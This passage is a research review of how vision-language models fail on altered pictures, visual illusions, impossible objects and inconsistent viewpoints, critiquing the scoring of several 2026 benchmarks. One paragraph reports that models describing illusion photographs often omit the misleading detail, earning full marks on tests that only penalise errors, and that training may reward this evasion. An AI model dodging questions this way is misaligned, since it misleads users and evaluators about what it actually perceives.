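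The expectation can also come from the image itself. In another task, the researchers drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models had never seen these grids, but when they miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of answers that matched the familiar number from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts a model to recall the usual answer. This is plausible, but removing the background also makes a small car badge easier to find, and the researchers redrew the pictures of flags and boards in a noticeably different form. A linear probe they trained on vision encoders recovered the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. The companies do not release the encoders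 of the five models above, so the probe must have used others. As with the colour grids, the probe's success does not prove that the language model can use the information.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one feature, such as a rabbit's ears, and most of the numbers are small enough that counting should be easy. Choosing from four answers, the 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below an open model, Gemma-4-31B, at 64.6%. The researchers turned reasoning off for these tests. In about 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the normal number, compared with about a third if it had picked randomly among the three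 wrong options.

Leaving the subject's name out of the question, for example by asking about "the animal" instead of "the parrot", made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual answer. Three remedies helped a little. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Reasoning, tested on four models, added 3.8 points.

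The models gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). A missing leg could be hidden behind another, and the question asked how many the subject has, so some of these answers may be reasonable guesses about a normal animal. This doesn't explain failing to count a third tail, which is visible in the image.

People scored 98.9% on normal pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, but each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who saw the picture for a few seconds. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The scores therefore show that a group can judge the pictures reliably, but they overstate how well one person does at a glance. In Vo and colleagues' test, people with limited viewing time scored between about 45%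 and 96%, although they could count legs almost perfectly in two seconds.

### Four versions of each illusion

Most of these tests compare an original with an altered picture. A model that fails on the altered picture may be relying on memory, or it may be unable to detect the change. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced VI-Probe, a set of 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, to separate these explanations. In the original Müller-Lyer figure, the lines have fins and are equal in length. The altered version keeps the fins but makes the lines unequal, with the difference increasing over ten steps. Each version also has a control image without fins.

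For every picture, the researchers asked two opposite questions, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are they different in length?" A model got credit only if it answered both correctly. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that always said "yes" would score zero. The rule matters for small models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave the same answer to both questions 46.8% of the time. GPT-5 did so in only 7.7% of pairs, but in another 31.1% its answers were consistent but wrong.

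To compare the effect of the change with and without inducers, the researchers divide one fall in accuracy by the other:

R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |equal control − unequal control|

(They add 0.001 to the lower part to avoid dividing by zero.) For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, so

R = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

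Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding vision, a value near 1 as competition between the two, and a value below 1 as weak vision. Here are seven of their 15 models, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Equal control | Unequal control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
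| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7 | 23.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 0.12 |

### What the controls reveal

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's score also fell sharply on the controls. Two lines without fins are not a famous figure, yet GPT-5 failed on nearly half of the controls with a real difference. Some differences may have been too small for it to detect, or it may tend to answer "same" when unsure, which would also make the equal controls easy. The fall on controls was about half as large as the fall on illusions. Without the controls, a tester would have attributed the entire fall on illusions to memory.

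The inducers still had a large effect of their own. On pictures with a real difference, GPT-5 scored 52.2% without inducers and 4.5% with them. On pictures without a difference, the inducers lowered its score by only 4.8 points. A model that recognises the figure and repeats the textbook answer would produce this pattern, because the textbook answer is right for the originals and wrong for the altered versions. If the fins had misled GPT-5 as they mislead people, it would often have called the equal lines unequal, but it rarely did.

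The same comparison gives a different result for two Claude models. With inducers present, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 21.0 points on the originals and 21.6 on the altered versions. Recall should have protected its answers on the originals, so the inducers probably interfered with the comparison in some other way, perhaps by cluttering the picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 38.3 points on the originals and only 10.9 on the altered versions, as if the inducers made equal things look unequal. Sun and colleagues describe Opus as showing competition and Haiku as putting perception first, but the separate losses are more informative than R.

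Two very different models can also have nearly the same R, as GPT-5-Nano (0.12) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.13) do. GPT-5-Nano was right about half the time or somewhat more on every kind of picture, whereas Qwen did well only on the equal controls. Qwen's drops were 8.3 points on illusions and 63.8 points on controls, although Sun and colleagues describe them as nearly identical.

Some individual illusions give clearer results than the average over all 27. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 94% of the unequal lines without fins and 1% of those with fins. It was also right every time the lines were equal. Recall is the most likely explanation, because the model could nearly always detect the difference when the fins were absent. Qwen3-VL-235B, by contrast, scored 99% on the altered Müller-Lyer figure but 0% on the altered Ebbinghaus figure, which shows two circles, each surrounded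 by a ring of other circles. A result from one illusion may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model.

In another test, Sun and colleagues removed the lines and left only the fins. GPT-5 still answered every time that the two lines were equal, which the researchers call pure hallucination. But the question implied that there were lines, the model could only answer yes or no, and the fins are themselves black lines of equal length. The Ebbinghaus figure without its two central circles is a fairer test, because the question is about orange circles and the picture has none. GPT-5 again answered "same" every time, whereas none of the Claude or Qwen models consistently did. Judging by the scores, each of these tests probably used only 11 pictures.

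The tests with differences of increasing strength are harder to interpret. A larger difference should be easier to detect, but GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength increased, while its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5%. The paper describes the gap between these accuracies as constant at about 62 points, which doesn't match those figures. The researchers also marked the strength at which people noticed a change about 95% of the time, and reported that many models kept giving the old answer well beyond it. The comparison with people is useful, but the scale needs a better explanation before the curves can count as evidence about memory.

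### Telling a model to look

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge "exclusively on direct visual perception". On the size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures from 2.0% to 66.0% but lowered it on the originals from 98.3% to 14.1%. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can detect the difference when it doesn't rely on memory.

The scores do not support that conclusion. A model that called every picture "different" would score 100% on the altered pictures and 0% on the originals. GPT-5's scores moved most of the way towards that pattern, so there is no sign that it could tell altered pictures from originals. With the same instruction, it could tell equal controls from unequal ones, scoring 100% on the equal ones and 65.4% on the unequal ones. GPT-5 may have understood "direct visual perception" as a request to describe how the figure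 looks. "Different" would then be a good description of an original illusion, though the grader counted it as wrong.

Changing the picture works better than changing the instruction. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition that used 630 original and altered illusions. The software first weakened or removed the parts of the picture that cause the illusion. For the Ebbinghaus figure, it isolated the two central circles, flipped the left half of the picture and laid it over the right half, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the pictures, with a prompt written for each type of illusion and a majority vote over five answers. The entry scored an average of 90.5% across the original and altered versions and came second.

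This result shows what a model can do with help from people who already know which illusion it will be given. Looking for a ring is also a different and easier task than comparing two sizes. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the researchers changed the prompt instead of the picture, telling the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. With that instruction, the model would miss a small but real difference in another set of drawings.

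### Drawing 25 illusions afresh

Eiji Watanabe tested later models in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, published in November 2026. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, varying the colours, sizes and positions, so that no model could have been trained on the same drawings. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, the fins swap places, so the other line looks longer, although the two lines are still equal.

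Watanabe asked about each picture in eight ways. One wording gave a false fact first ("In fact, the bottom line is slightly longer"), one was neutral, one warned against being fooled, and one asked for the physical fact. The other four revealed more and more about the figure: that it was an illusion, what kind, its name, and finally the true answer. Apart from the question about physical fact, every wording asked how the picture looks. With three phrasings of each wording and 16 repetitions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking, gave

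300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 460,800 answers.

The models still gave the illusory answer to questions about a figure's appearance after being told it was an illusion. People also keep seeing an illusion after being told about it, so this result doesn't show whether the models were answering from memory. Testing that requires checking whether their answers depend on the particular drawing.

For the 13 illusions in which one side looks longer, larger or lighter, or turns in a particular direction, Watanabe measured this with

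D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

A model that follows the inducers every time gets D = 1, while one that always answers "top" gets 0.5, because reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the bottom. Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.81 on the neutral question and 0.85 after being told the truth. On the Müller-Lyer figure it scored 1.00 both times.

For the other 12 illusions, the models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether straight lines look bent. Watanabe scored these by subtracting the share of illusory answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. If a model answers that the lines look bent 90% of the time for the illusion and 20% of the time for the control, the effect of the inducers is 70 percentage points.

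With both measures combined, Sonnet with thinking gave answers that depended on the drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions, even after it had been told the truth. The number was 13 for Sonnet without thinking, 14 for Haiku with thinking and 6 for Haiku without it. Sonnet also seemed to rely on the drawing when Watanabe gave it a false fact. Its answers still favoured the illusory side after he told it that the opposite line was longer, although on control images it usually named whichever side he had called longer.

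For five figures, the models gave the illusory answer for the controls too. The Kanizsa triangle is a white triangle that people see between three notched discs. In the control, the notches face outwards and no triangle appears, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of answers, and Sonnet reported it more often than in the illusion itself. The models also called the untwisted version of the Fraser spiral a spiral, and in 94% to 100% of answers they reported movement in the controls for two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings. They evidently recognised the general layout and gave the answer that usually goes with it.

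The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, shows that recognition and the details of a picture can both contribute to one answer. All the models reported rotation in the control, which people see as still. Haiku named the same direction whichever way the pattern ran. When Sonnet with thinking named a direction, it matched the drawing 99% of the time. Sonnet's claim that the pattern rotates could have come from memory, but the direction it named depended on the picture.

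A high value of D rules out a memorised answer such as "the top line", but it does not prove that the model perceives one line as longer. Textbooks also explain which arrangement of fins makes a line look longer. A model that has learned this rule and can detect which way the fins point could pick the line that looks longer to people in any new drawing, even if its vision encoder represented both lines as equal. Watanabe accepts that his data cannot separate the two possibilities. A probe could help. Researchers could train it to estimate line length from pictures without fins, then add the fins and check whether its estimates change in the same way as people's.

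### Why the results seem to conflict

GPT-5 and several Claude models in VI-Probe repeated the textbook answer when it was wrong. A year later, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusory answer when asked about physical fact, and it detected real differences of 10% in 99% to 100% of cases. Watanabe did not test whether newer models have overcome the problem, however. His real differences appeared only in control images, and whenever the inducers were present, the two targets were equal. A model could therefore answer every factual question about the Müller-Lyer figure correctly by remembering that its lines are equal. His test had no equivalent of the altered illusions on which GPT-5 scored 4.5%.

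The two studies differ in other ways that could affect the scores:

- **Models.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 45.1% of VI-Probe's unequal controls, so Sonnet 5.5 may simply be better at comparing plain shapes.
- **Pictures.** VI-Probe varies the size of the difference in ten steps and includes tasks such as judging whether lines are straight. Watanabe used a 10% difference for 11 illusions with a measurable property. Some of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 may therefore come from easier pictures.
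- **Wording.** "Are the two black lines of equal length?" already contains the textbook answer and does not specify fact or appearance. Watanabe's factual question, "Which line is actually longer?", does specify this and offers "same" as one of three answers.
- **Scoring.** VI-Probe gives credit only for two correct answers to opposite questions, so a model that is right 80% of the time on each, independently, would score 64%. Watanabe scored single answers.

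Watanabe published the code that draws his figures, so filling the gap would be fairly easy. A tester could make one Müller-Lyer line 10% longer, add fins that exaggerate the difference in half the drawings and oppose it in the other half, and ask which line is actually longer. A model that relies on memory would answer "same" every time, while one that compares the lines accurately would always be right. A model whose perception is distorted by the fins, as people's is, would do well when they exaggerate the difference and badly when they oppose it.

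Until someone runs this test, there is no reason to assume that the newest models have stopped relying on memory. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on altered objects in *CounterCount*, which suggests that the problem lasted at least until that model, although those pictures did not show illusions and the model ran with reasoning turned off.

### Photographs of real scenes

Textbook answers are less useful for accidental illusions in photographs, such as a shadow that looks like a hole. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IllusionReasoning, a set of 650 unedited photographs of this kind with more than 3,000 questions about them. About two-fifths of the questions ask whether something is present or true, another two-fifths ask for a description, and one-fifth ask for the cause of the illusion. One photograph shows a van with a grey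 convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether the scene contains a real grey convertible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all had difficulty with it.

With thinking turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score at 61.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.2% and the open Qwen3.5-397B at 57.3%. Scores varied considerably by category. GPT-5.5 scored 69.0% on things that resemble something else, such as a rock that looks like a face, but 50.7% on illusions caused by an object's shape or by something covering part of it.

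Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is less advanced than developers claim, but they give no human score for comparison. They kept only photographs that had misled their annotators at first sight in the way the uploader described, so people who answered quickly would also make many mistakes. People with more time might do very well. The photographs may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers found them by searching for "optical illusions in the real world", and popular pictures of this kind often appear online with an explanation.

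GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200. However, its instructions were to mark a reply about the cause of an illusion correct if any one of several explanations in it matched the reference answer. A model could therefore raise its score by listing more causes.

This may explain part of the benefit of thinking, which raised scores on questions about causes for every model tested with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65.6% to 69.0% and Qwen3.6-27B from 53.9% to 62.2%. On questions about whether something was present or true, thinking helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and two others but lowered the scores of all three Qwen models, with Qwen3.5-397B falling from 68.0% to 64.7%. The paper also reports that models were better at choosing the cause from a list without thinking. That was true of the Qwen models and GLM-4.6V, but thinking raised Gemini's score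 from 73.5% to 80.8% and also helped GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.0. The harm from "overthinking" that the paper describes therefore applies to only some model families.

When the researchers asked only for a description, roughly 30% to 60% of the replies favoured neither the illusion nor the truth. Most of these left out the misleading part of the picture and described something less important. Such a reply contains no false statement, so it would get full marks on a test that only penalises errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training can reward the same evasion, and recommend asking models several direct questions about the part of the picture that misleads people.

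## Judging whether a scene could exist

Zhao and colleagues' photographs all show real scenes, yet models misread many of them. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 60.7% of their questions about pictures in which distance, perspective or overlap misleads the viewer. A drawing, however, may show a scene that could not exist. The old programs could reject such a drawing by labelling its lines and solving equations for its depths. A VLM has no explicit test of this kind, so only experiments can show whether it has learned an equivalent.

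### Cubes that nobody could build

A drawing of a cube made of thin bars shows what such a test has to do. The drawing has two equal squares, the second a little above and to the right of the first, with their matching corners joined. The bars cross at two points, and at each crossing one bar has to pass in front of the other. If the lower square is in front at both crossings, the drawing shows a cube from above, and if the upper square is in front at both, it shows a cube from below. If each square is in front at one crossing, no cube with straight bars and square corners fits. Of the four ways to draw the crossings, two are therefore possible and two are impossible. Each crossing looks ordinary on its own, so a viewer has to compare them.

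In *Discrimination of Possible and Impossible Objects in Infancy*, Shuwairi, Albert and Johnson (2007) showed cubes of this type to thirty infants about four months old, ten in each of three experiments. In the first two, each infant saw a cube with a coloured shape covering the critical crossing until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. The infant then saw complete cubes, alternating between possible and impossible ones, while an observer who could not see the screen recorded how long the infant looked. In the third experiment, infants saw only the complete cubes.

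| Pictures | Impossible cube | Possible cube | Share of looking time on the impossible cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph-like, after the covered cube | 15.7 s | 6.4 s | 70% |
| Line drawings, after the covered cube | 8.3 s | 5.3 s | 61% |
| Line drawings only | 22.8 s | 17.2 s | 58% |

Shuwairi and colleagues conclude that infants can detect the inconsistency from the lines alone, without shading or practice. They accept that the infants may have responded to depth cues without perceiving depth, since earlier studies found that infants do not use such cues to guide reaching until about seven months. Because each experiment compared one possible cube with one impossible cube, infants who liked looking at an unbroken upright bar could also have produced the same result. Showing all four drawings would rule out this simpler explanation.

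Longer looking is not specific to impossible things either. Stahl and Feigenson (2024) say in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* that children show more interest in both improbable and impossible events from infancy onwards. The cube experiments are good evidence that four-month-olds can tell the pictures apart, but weaker evidence that they find one of them impossible.

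Several older studies cited by Shuwairi and colleagues found that adults readily sort simple drawings into possible and impossible objects. One of these studies, by Daniel Schacter and colleagues in 1990, concerned implicit memory, the effect of having seen something before on a later task in which people are not asked about it. Its title states the conclusion that implicit memory for unfamiliar objects depends on access to "structural descriptions", or records of how an object's parts fit together. Impossible objects are useful for testing this idea because they have no consistent structural description.

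*Evidence for similar early but not late representation* used pairs of possible and impossible objects that differed only in small details. It found evidence that people represent the two kinds similarly at first and differently later. People may start with the parts, which are all acceptable, and then fail to combine them, but other processes could produce the same pattern. People do miss some contradictions, such as the one in Huffman's truncated pyramid.

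### Picking the impossible drawing

Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024), in *IllusionVQA*, put two drawings side by side and asked which object was geometrically impossible. The options were left, right, both and neither. They built 1,000 questions from 40 impossible and 20 ordinary objects, with 250 questions for each answer, and gave priority to pairs that looked alike. Guessing would score 25%. Some models also received four solved examples, with or without an instruction to reason in writing. The later scores come from a poster by Shahgir and colleagues. All are from 2024 and in per cent:

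| Model | No examples | Four examples | Four examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 40.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 43.5 | 41.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.9 | 47.4 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

Three students answered 200 of the questions without a single mistake, taking under six seconds each on average.

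A model gets a question right only if it judges both drawings correctly. If the two judgements are independent and each is correct with probability a, the model's score is a². GPT-4V's score of 40% then corresponds to about 63% accuracy per drawing, and the best score in the table, 53.8%, to about 73%. These models could distinguish the two kinds of object to some extent, but far less well than the students.

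The number of questions also makes the test look larger than it is. Each impossible drawing appears about 25 times and each ordinary one about 50 times. A model that always misjudges one ordinary drawing loses about 5% of its score, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to a single picture.

In a control test, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro always picked out a given brand of sports car from the same kind of layout. The models therefore understood the question format and could tell left from right. But recognising a brand depends on familiar details, so the control does not show that they could compare the geometry of two ordinary drawings. Geometry seems to have been only part of the difficulty. When Shahgir and colleagues asked about the four solved examples, with the answers still in the prompt, both models got some wrong.

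Famous figures pose a different problem, because a model can call the Penrose triangle impossible from memory. To reduce this risk, Shahgir and colleagues discarded any illusion that GPT-4V could describe accurately. This removed many pictures that GPT-4V knew, but it also left a higher share of pictures on which GPT-4V fails, which probably lowered its score. The filter doesn't reduce the risk for later models. Their training data may include the drawings, which came from public websites, so a current model could do well on this test without checking any of the junctions.

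Hou, Liu and colleagues tested newer models in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), though mostly on pictures from the web and existing collections. On geometric and spatial illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% or 90%, depending on how the researchers extracted its answers, and people scored 99%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 61% on the same questions without the pictures, so the wording of the questions could explain much of the models' success.

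The wording of the questions did not help models with the "visual anomalies", which include structural impossibilities as well as oddities such as a hand with six fingers. Without the pictures, GPT-4-Turbo got only 3% of these right, where random choice would give 28%. With the pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 44% and people 87%. Some leading models did worse than random choice, including o3 at 22%. They may have chosen the normal answer, as models did with the five-legged dogs, or "Not sure", which was always an option and never correct. Because the category mixes impossible objects with unusual ones, its average does not measure how well a model detects a contradiction in geometry.

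The bar cube would make a cleaner test. A program could draw all four versions at any size, proportion and angle, half of them possible. A model could not pass by recognising the famous impossible cube, because all four versions have the same outline and each crossing is ordinary. The tester should also ask which bar is in front at each crossing. A model that gets both crossings right but still calls an impossible cube possible has failed to combine them. If it gets a crossing wrong, it may not have seen that crossing clearly.

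### A chair from the wrong viewpoint

Two pictures can contradict each other even if neither looks impossible alone. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, published in April 2026, made such pairs from three views of the same room:

1. They chose an object that is visible in all three views, such as a chair, and that fills 5% to 10% of the picture.
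2. They erased it from the second view, and software filled the gap with a plausible background.
3. They cut the same object out of the third view, scaled it to its former size and pasted it into the gap.

The model receives the first view and the altered second view. The walls and other furniture change as they should when a camera moves, but the chair appears as it would from a different camera position. Letters mark the larger objects in the first view, and the model has to name the one that does not fit. The rooms come from Hypersim, a collection of realistic computer-generated interiors with exact depths and outlines. The program made over 10,000 pairs, and Khangaonkar and colleagues selected 615 of them by hand.

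These pairs are impossible only if nothing in the room moved, because someone could have turned the chair between two real photographs. As with Sugihara's solids, "impossible" depends on the stated conditions.

People found the altered object in 84.8% of pairs, while random guessing would find it in 7.9%. GPT-5 did best among the models, scoring 34.2% at its low reasoning setting, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 29% at all three settings. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.6% in its ordinary version and 25.2% in its thinking version. More reasoning clearly did not help, but the evidence that it hurt accuracy is weaker, because GPT-5's drop from low to high was only about 25 pairs.

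Khangaonkar and colleagues also divided the pairs by object distance, scene brightness and object pose. They called a pose plausible if the camera had rolled less than 5 degrees between the second and third views, so that the pasted object stands roughly level. Otherwise it leans, or hovers with some of its legs off the floor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pairs | People | GPT-5, low | Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | Qwen3-VL-8B |
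|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close object | 83.3 | 27.3 | 30.7 | 26.8 |
| Mid-distance object | 87.3 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Far object | 83.8 | 45.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Dark scene | 82.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 27.8 |
| Medium light | 85.4 | 36.6 | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| Bright scene | 86.8 | 35.6 | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| Leaning object | 86.3 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Level object | 80.1 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 21.0 |

GPT-5 scored 18 points higher on distant objects than on close ones, a gap too large to be chance with about 205 pairs in each group. Of the 20 models and settings in Khangaonkar and colleagues' full results, ten did better on distant objects, nine did worse and one did equally well, which does not support their report that most models share GPT-5's pattern. The effect of lighting also varied, as people did best in bright scenes while Gemini and Qwen did worst in them.

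The division by pose matters most for interpreting the test, because a leaning chair looks wrong in the second picture alone and a model can find it without comparing the views. Level objects better test whether a model compares the views. GPT-5 scored 30.4% on them, and people scored 80.1%.

When two models failed on the same pair, they rarely chose the same wrong object. If they had shared a mistaken interpretation of the scene, their errors should have matched more often.

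### Editing traces and answer choices

Cutting and pasting leaves marks, and a model could detect those instead of comparing viewpoints. To test this, Khangaonkar and colleagues erased the object from the second view and pasted the same image of it back, which left editing marks but no contradiction. They also tested the second view unedited. The question has no right answer in either control, so the table shows how often, as a percentage, the model still chose the object the researchers had selected.

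| Model | Object from another view | Same object pasted back | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 34.2 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 29.4 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 |

Pasting the object back made almost no difference, so the marks that pasting leaves do not attract these models. However, this control does not reproduce every trace of inserting an object from another view. Unlike the original object, which fits its old outline exactly, the inserted one exposes more of the filled-in background and keeps the shading from its own view. A model could respond to this mismatch without working out how the object should have turned.

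Larger traces do give the object away. When the researchers erased a much wider area around it, GPT-5's score rose to 48.0%. (The paper gives the normal margin as 20% in one place and 5% in another. The scores of all four models rose clearly only at 50%, so the discrepancy probably matters little.)

The last column shows a larger problem with the comparison. Even without an edit to create a contradiction, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the selected object 22.0% of the time, nearly three times the 7.9% expected from random choice. The selected object is always fairly large and visible in both views, and models seem to favour such objects. Subtracting the no-edit score gives a fairer measure, by which the contradiction adds 20.5 points for GPT-5, 14.1 for Gemini and 5.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini's choices therefore depended much more on the contradiction than Qwen's did, although their main results are almost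 equal.

The same preference explains why extra answer choices made little difference. Random guessing would score 12.3% on pairs with 5 to 10 letters and 4.1% on pairs with 21 to 26, while GPT-5's score fell only from 37.0% to 31.3%. A model that considers only a few prominent objects is barely affected by letters on the others. People chose from the same letters, so the format cannot explain their 50-point lead. But Khangaonkar and colleagues ran the paste-back control only on models, so some of the human score could come from noticing a bad join.

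The test's format also reveals to everyone that something is wrong, and a model can never answer that two views are consistent. A robot or a photo checker would first have to decide whether anything was wrong.

Training on the generated pairs raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 24.7% to 69.2% on rooms it had not seen. The same training added only one to two points on existing tests of relative depth, matching points and reasoning across views. Training on pairs made from photographs of real places produced a larger gain on reasoning across views, from 37.6% to 43.6%. The small gains suggest that the model learned something of general use, but much of the improvement on the main task could come from learning to recognise this editing method. Running the paste-back control on the trained model would help to test this.

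The results show that the models of 2025 extracted some information about whether two views agree, but not enough to find the fault reliably. They do not show which step failed. A model may have misjudged the chair's direction, matched it to the wrong chair, or interpreted both views correctly but not compared them. The newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better.

### Impossible or merely strange

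Bayes' rule distinguishes a Penrose triangle from a cat larger than a house. For the triangle, P(image | scene) is zero for every scene of the permitted kind, so changing the prior makes no difference. A scene containing a giant cat could produce exactly the image observed, but its prior, P(scene), is tiny. A glass of water floating in mid-air also has ordinary geometry. It is physically impossible, but a photographer could take the same picture using a glass on a hidden support.

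These cases need different abilities. A model can identify the floating glass as strange using only the fact that glasses do not float, which it can learn from text. The impossible cube breaks no rule about familiar objects, so the model has to work out the depths of the cube's parts.

Lin, Su and colleagues tested the first ability in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026). They used GPT-4.1 to write descriptions of strange scenes and an image generator to draw them. Five people then checked the results. The scenes break expectations in five ways: an unlikely setting (a boat in a bathroom), an unlikely property (a black banana), an extreme size, a physical impossibility, and a state or function that makes no sense (a burning ice cube). Each picture has six questions, on topics such as colour, number and what is strange about the scene, for a total of 4,698.

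GPT-4.1 scored highest of the eight models, at 60.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. On ordinary pictures made in the same way, it scored 86.1%. A picture counts only if the model answers all six questions correctly, so a model that is right on 92% of questions, independently, would score 0.92⁶ ≈ 61%.

The comparison with ordinary pictures is also flawed. An ordinary picture has nothing strange in it, so Lin and colleagues replaced the question about the anomaly with one about common sense. The models answered the common-sense question correctly more than 95% of the time when shown random noise instead of the picture, so part of the 26-point gap comes from that question being easier. The models were also old by November 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the newest.

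GPT-4.1 scored 61.6% on the physically impossible scenes and 62.3% on the unlikely settings, so floating objects were no harder for it than misplaced ones. It scored only 45.5% on burning ice and similar scenes. These scores are not evidence for or against an internal three-dimensional model, because a system could answer nearly all the questions by recognising the objects, their properties and their rough positions.

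A video can show an impossible event even when each frame is plausible on its own. According to *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events*, infants look longer when a car seems to pass through a solid wall than when it stops, and they later remember objects that behaved impossibly better than ordinary ones. Khangaonkar and colleagues cite VideoHallu, a 2025 test whose synthetic videos violate rules such as gravity and object permanence, as evidence of a gap in models' reasoning about events. A model that misses a vanishing ball may have failed to track it from frame to frame, so failing on such videos doesn't necessarily show a poor grasp of geometry.

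Khangaonkar and colleagues also treated their own pairs as frames of a video. Developers often grade generated videos by asking a VLM whether a clip shows what its caption describes. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o, it scored the genuine pair higher than the altered one 50.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. The caption fits both versions, so GPT-4o may have answered the question correctly. The result still matters to anyone who uses such scores to judge realism, because a chair that turns by itself would not lower them.

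### Answers that should agree

A system with a sound internal model of a scene should base its answers on the solid objects, not on their flat images. *Tri-Bench* (Bendkhale, 2025) tested this by asking four VLMs about triangles photographed either straight on or at a tilt. The prompt mentioned a square border around the triangle, which gives enough information to correct for the tilt. On average, the models' answers matched the triangle's true shape about 69% of the time and its shape in the flat image about 72% of the time. A straight view preserves the shape, so only the tilted photographs can separate the two, and the difference in those photographs could be larger than the overall average shows. The result suggests that the models relied partly on the flat image. A system that relied on it completely would find no contradiction in a Penrose triangle, which is possible as a flat pattern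 of lines.

Answers about one object should also agree with each other. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026) tested people and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on newly generated objects, each made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown from two opposite sides. All the objects are possible, but the questions require combining information in the way that a check for contradictions does. The hardest task was counting the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best model. Some models did better than people on simpler judgements, such as whether the object would fit into a box.

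Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, got 3.0% of the lists right from the solid objects and 52.4% when the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles. Most of the errors on tiles came from confusing gold with yellow, so counting was not the main difficulty. With the solid objects, each view hides some blocks and the model has to combine the views. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two difficulties.

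A probe recovered the full list for 65.0% of objects from the image information that enters the language model. Training Qwen's language model on the task, with the vision encoder unchanged, raised its score to 68.6%. The probe and the language model were trained on the same 800 objects, and their similar scores suggest that the encoder already supplied most of what the task required. Neither result proves that the model represents the object as a solid, because a list of colour counts can be correct without any record of where the blocks are.

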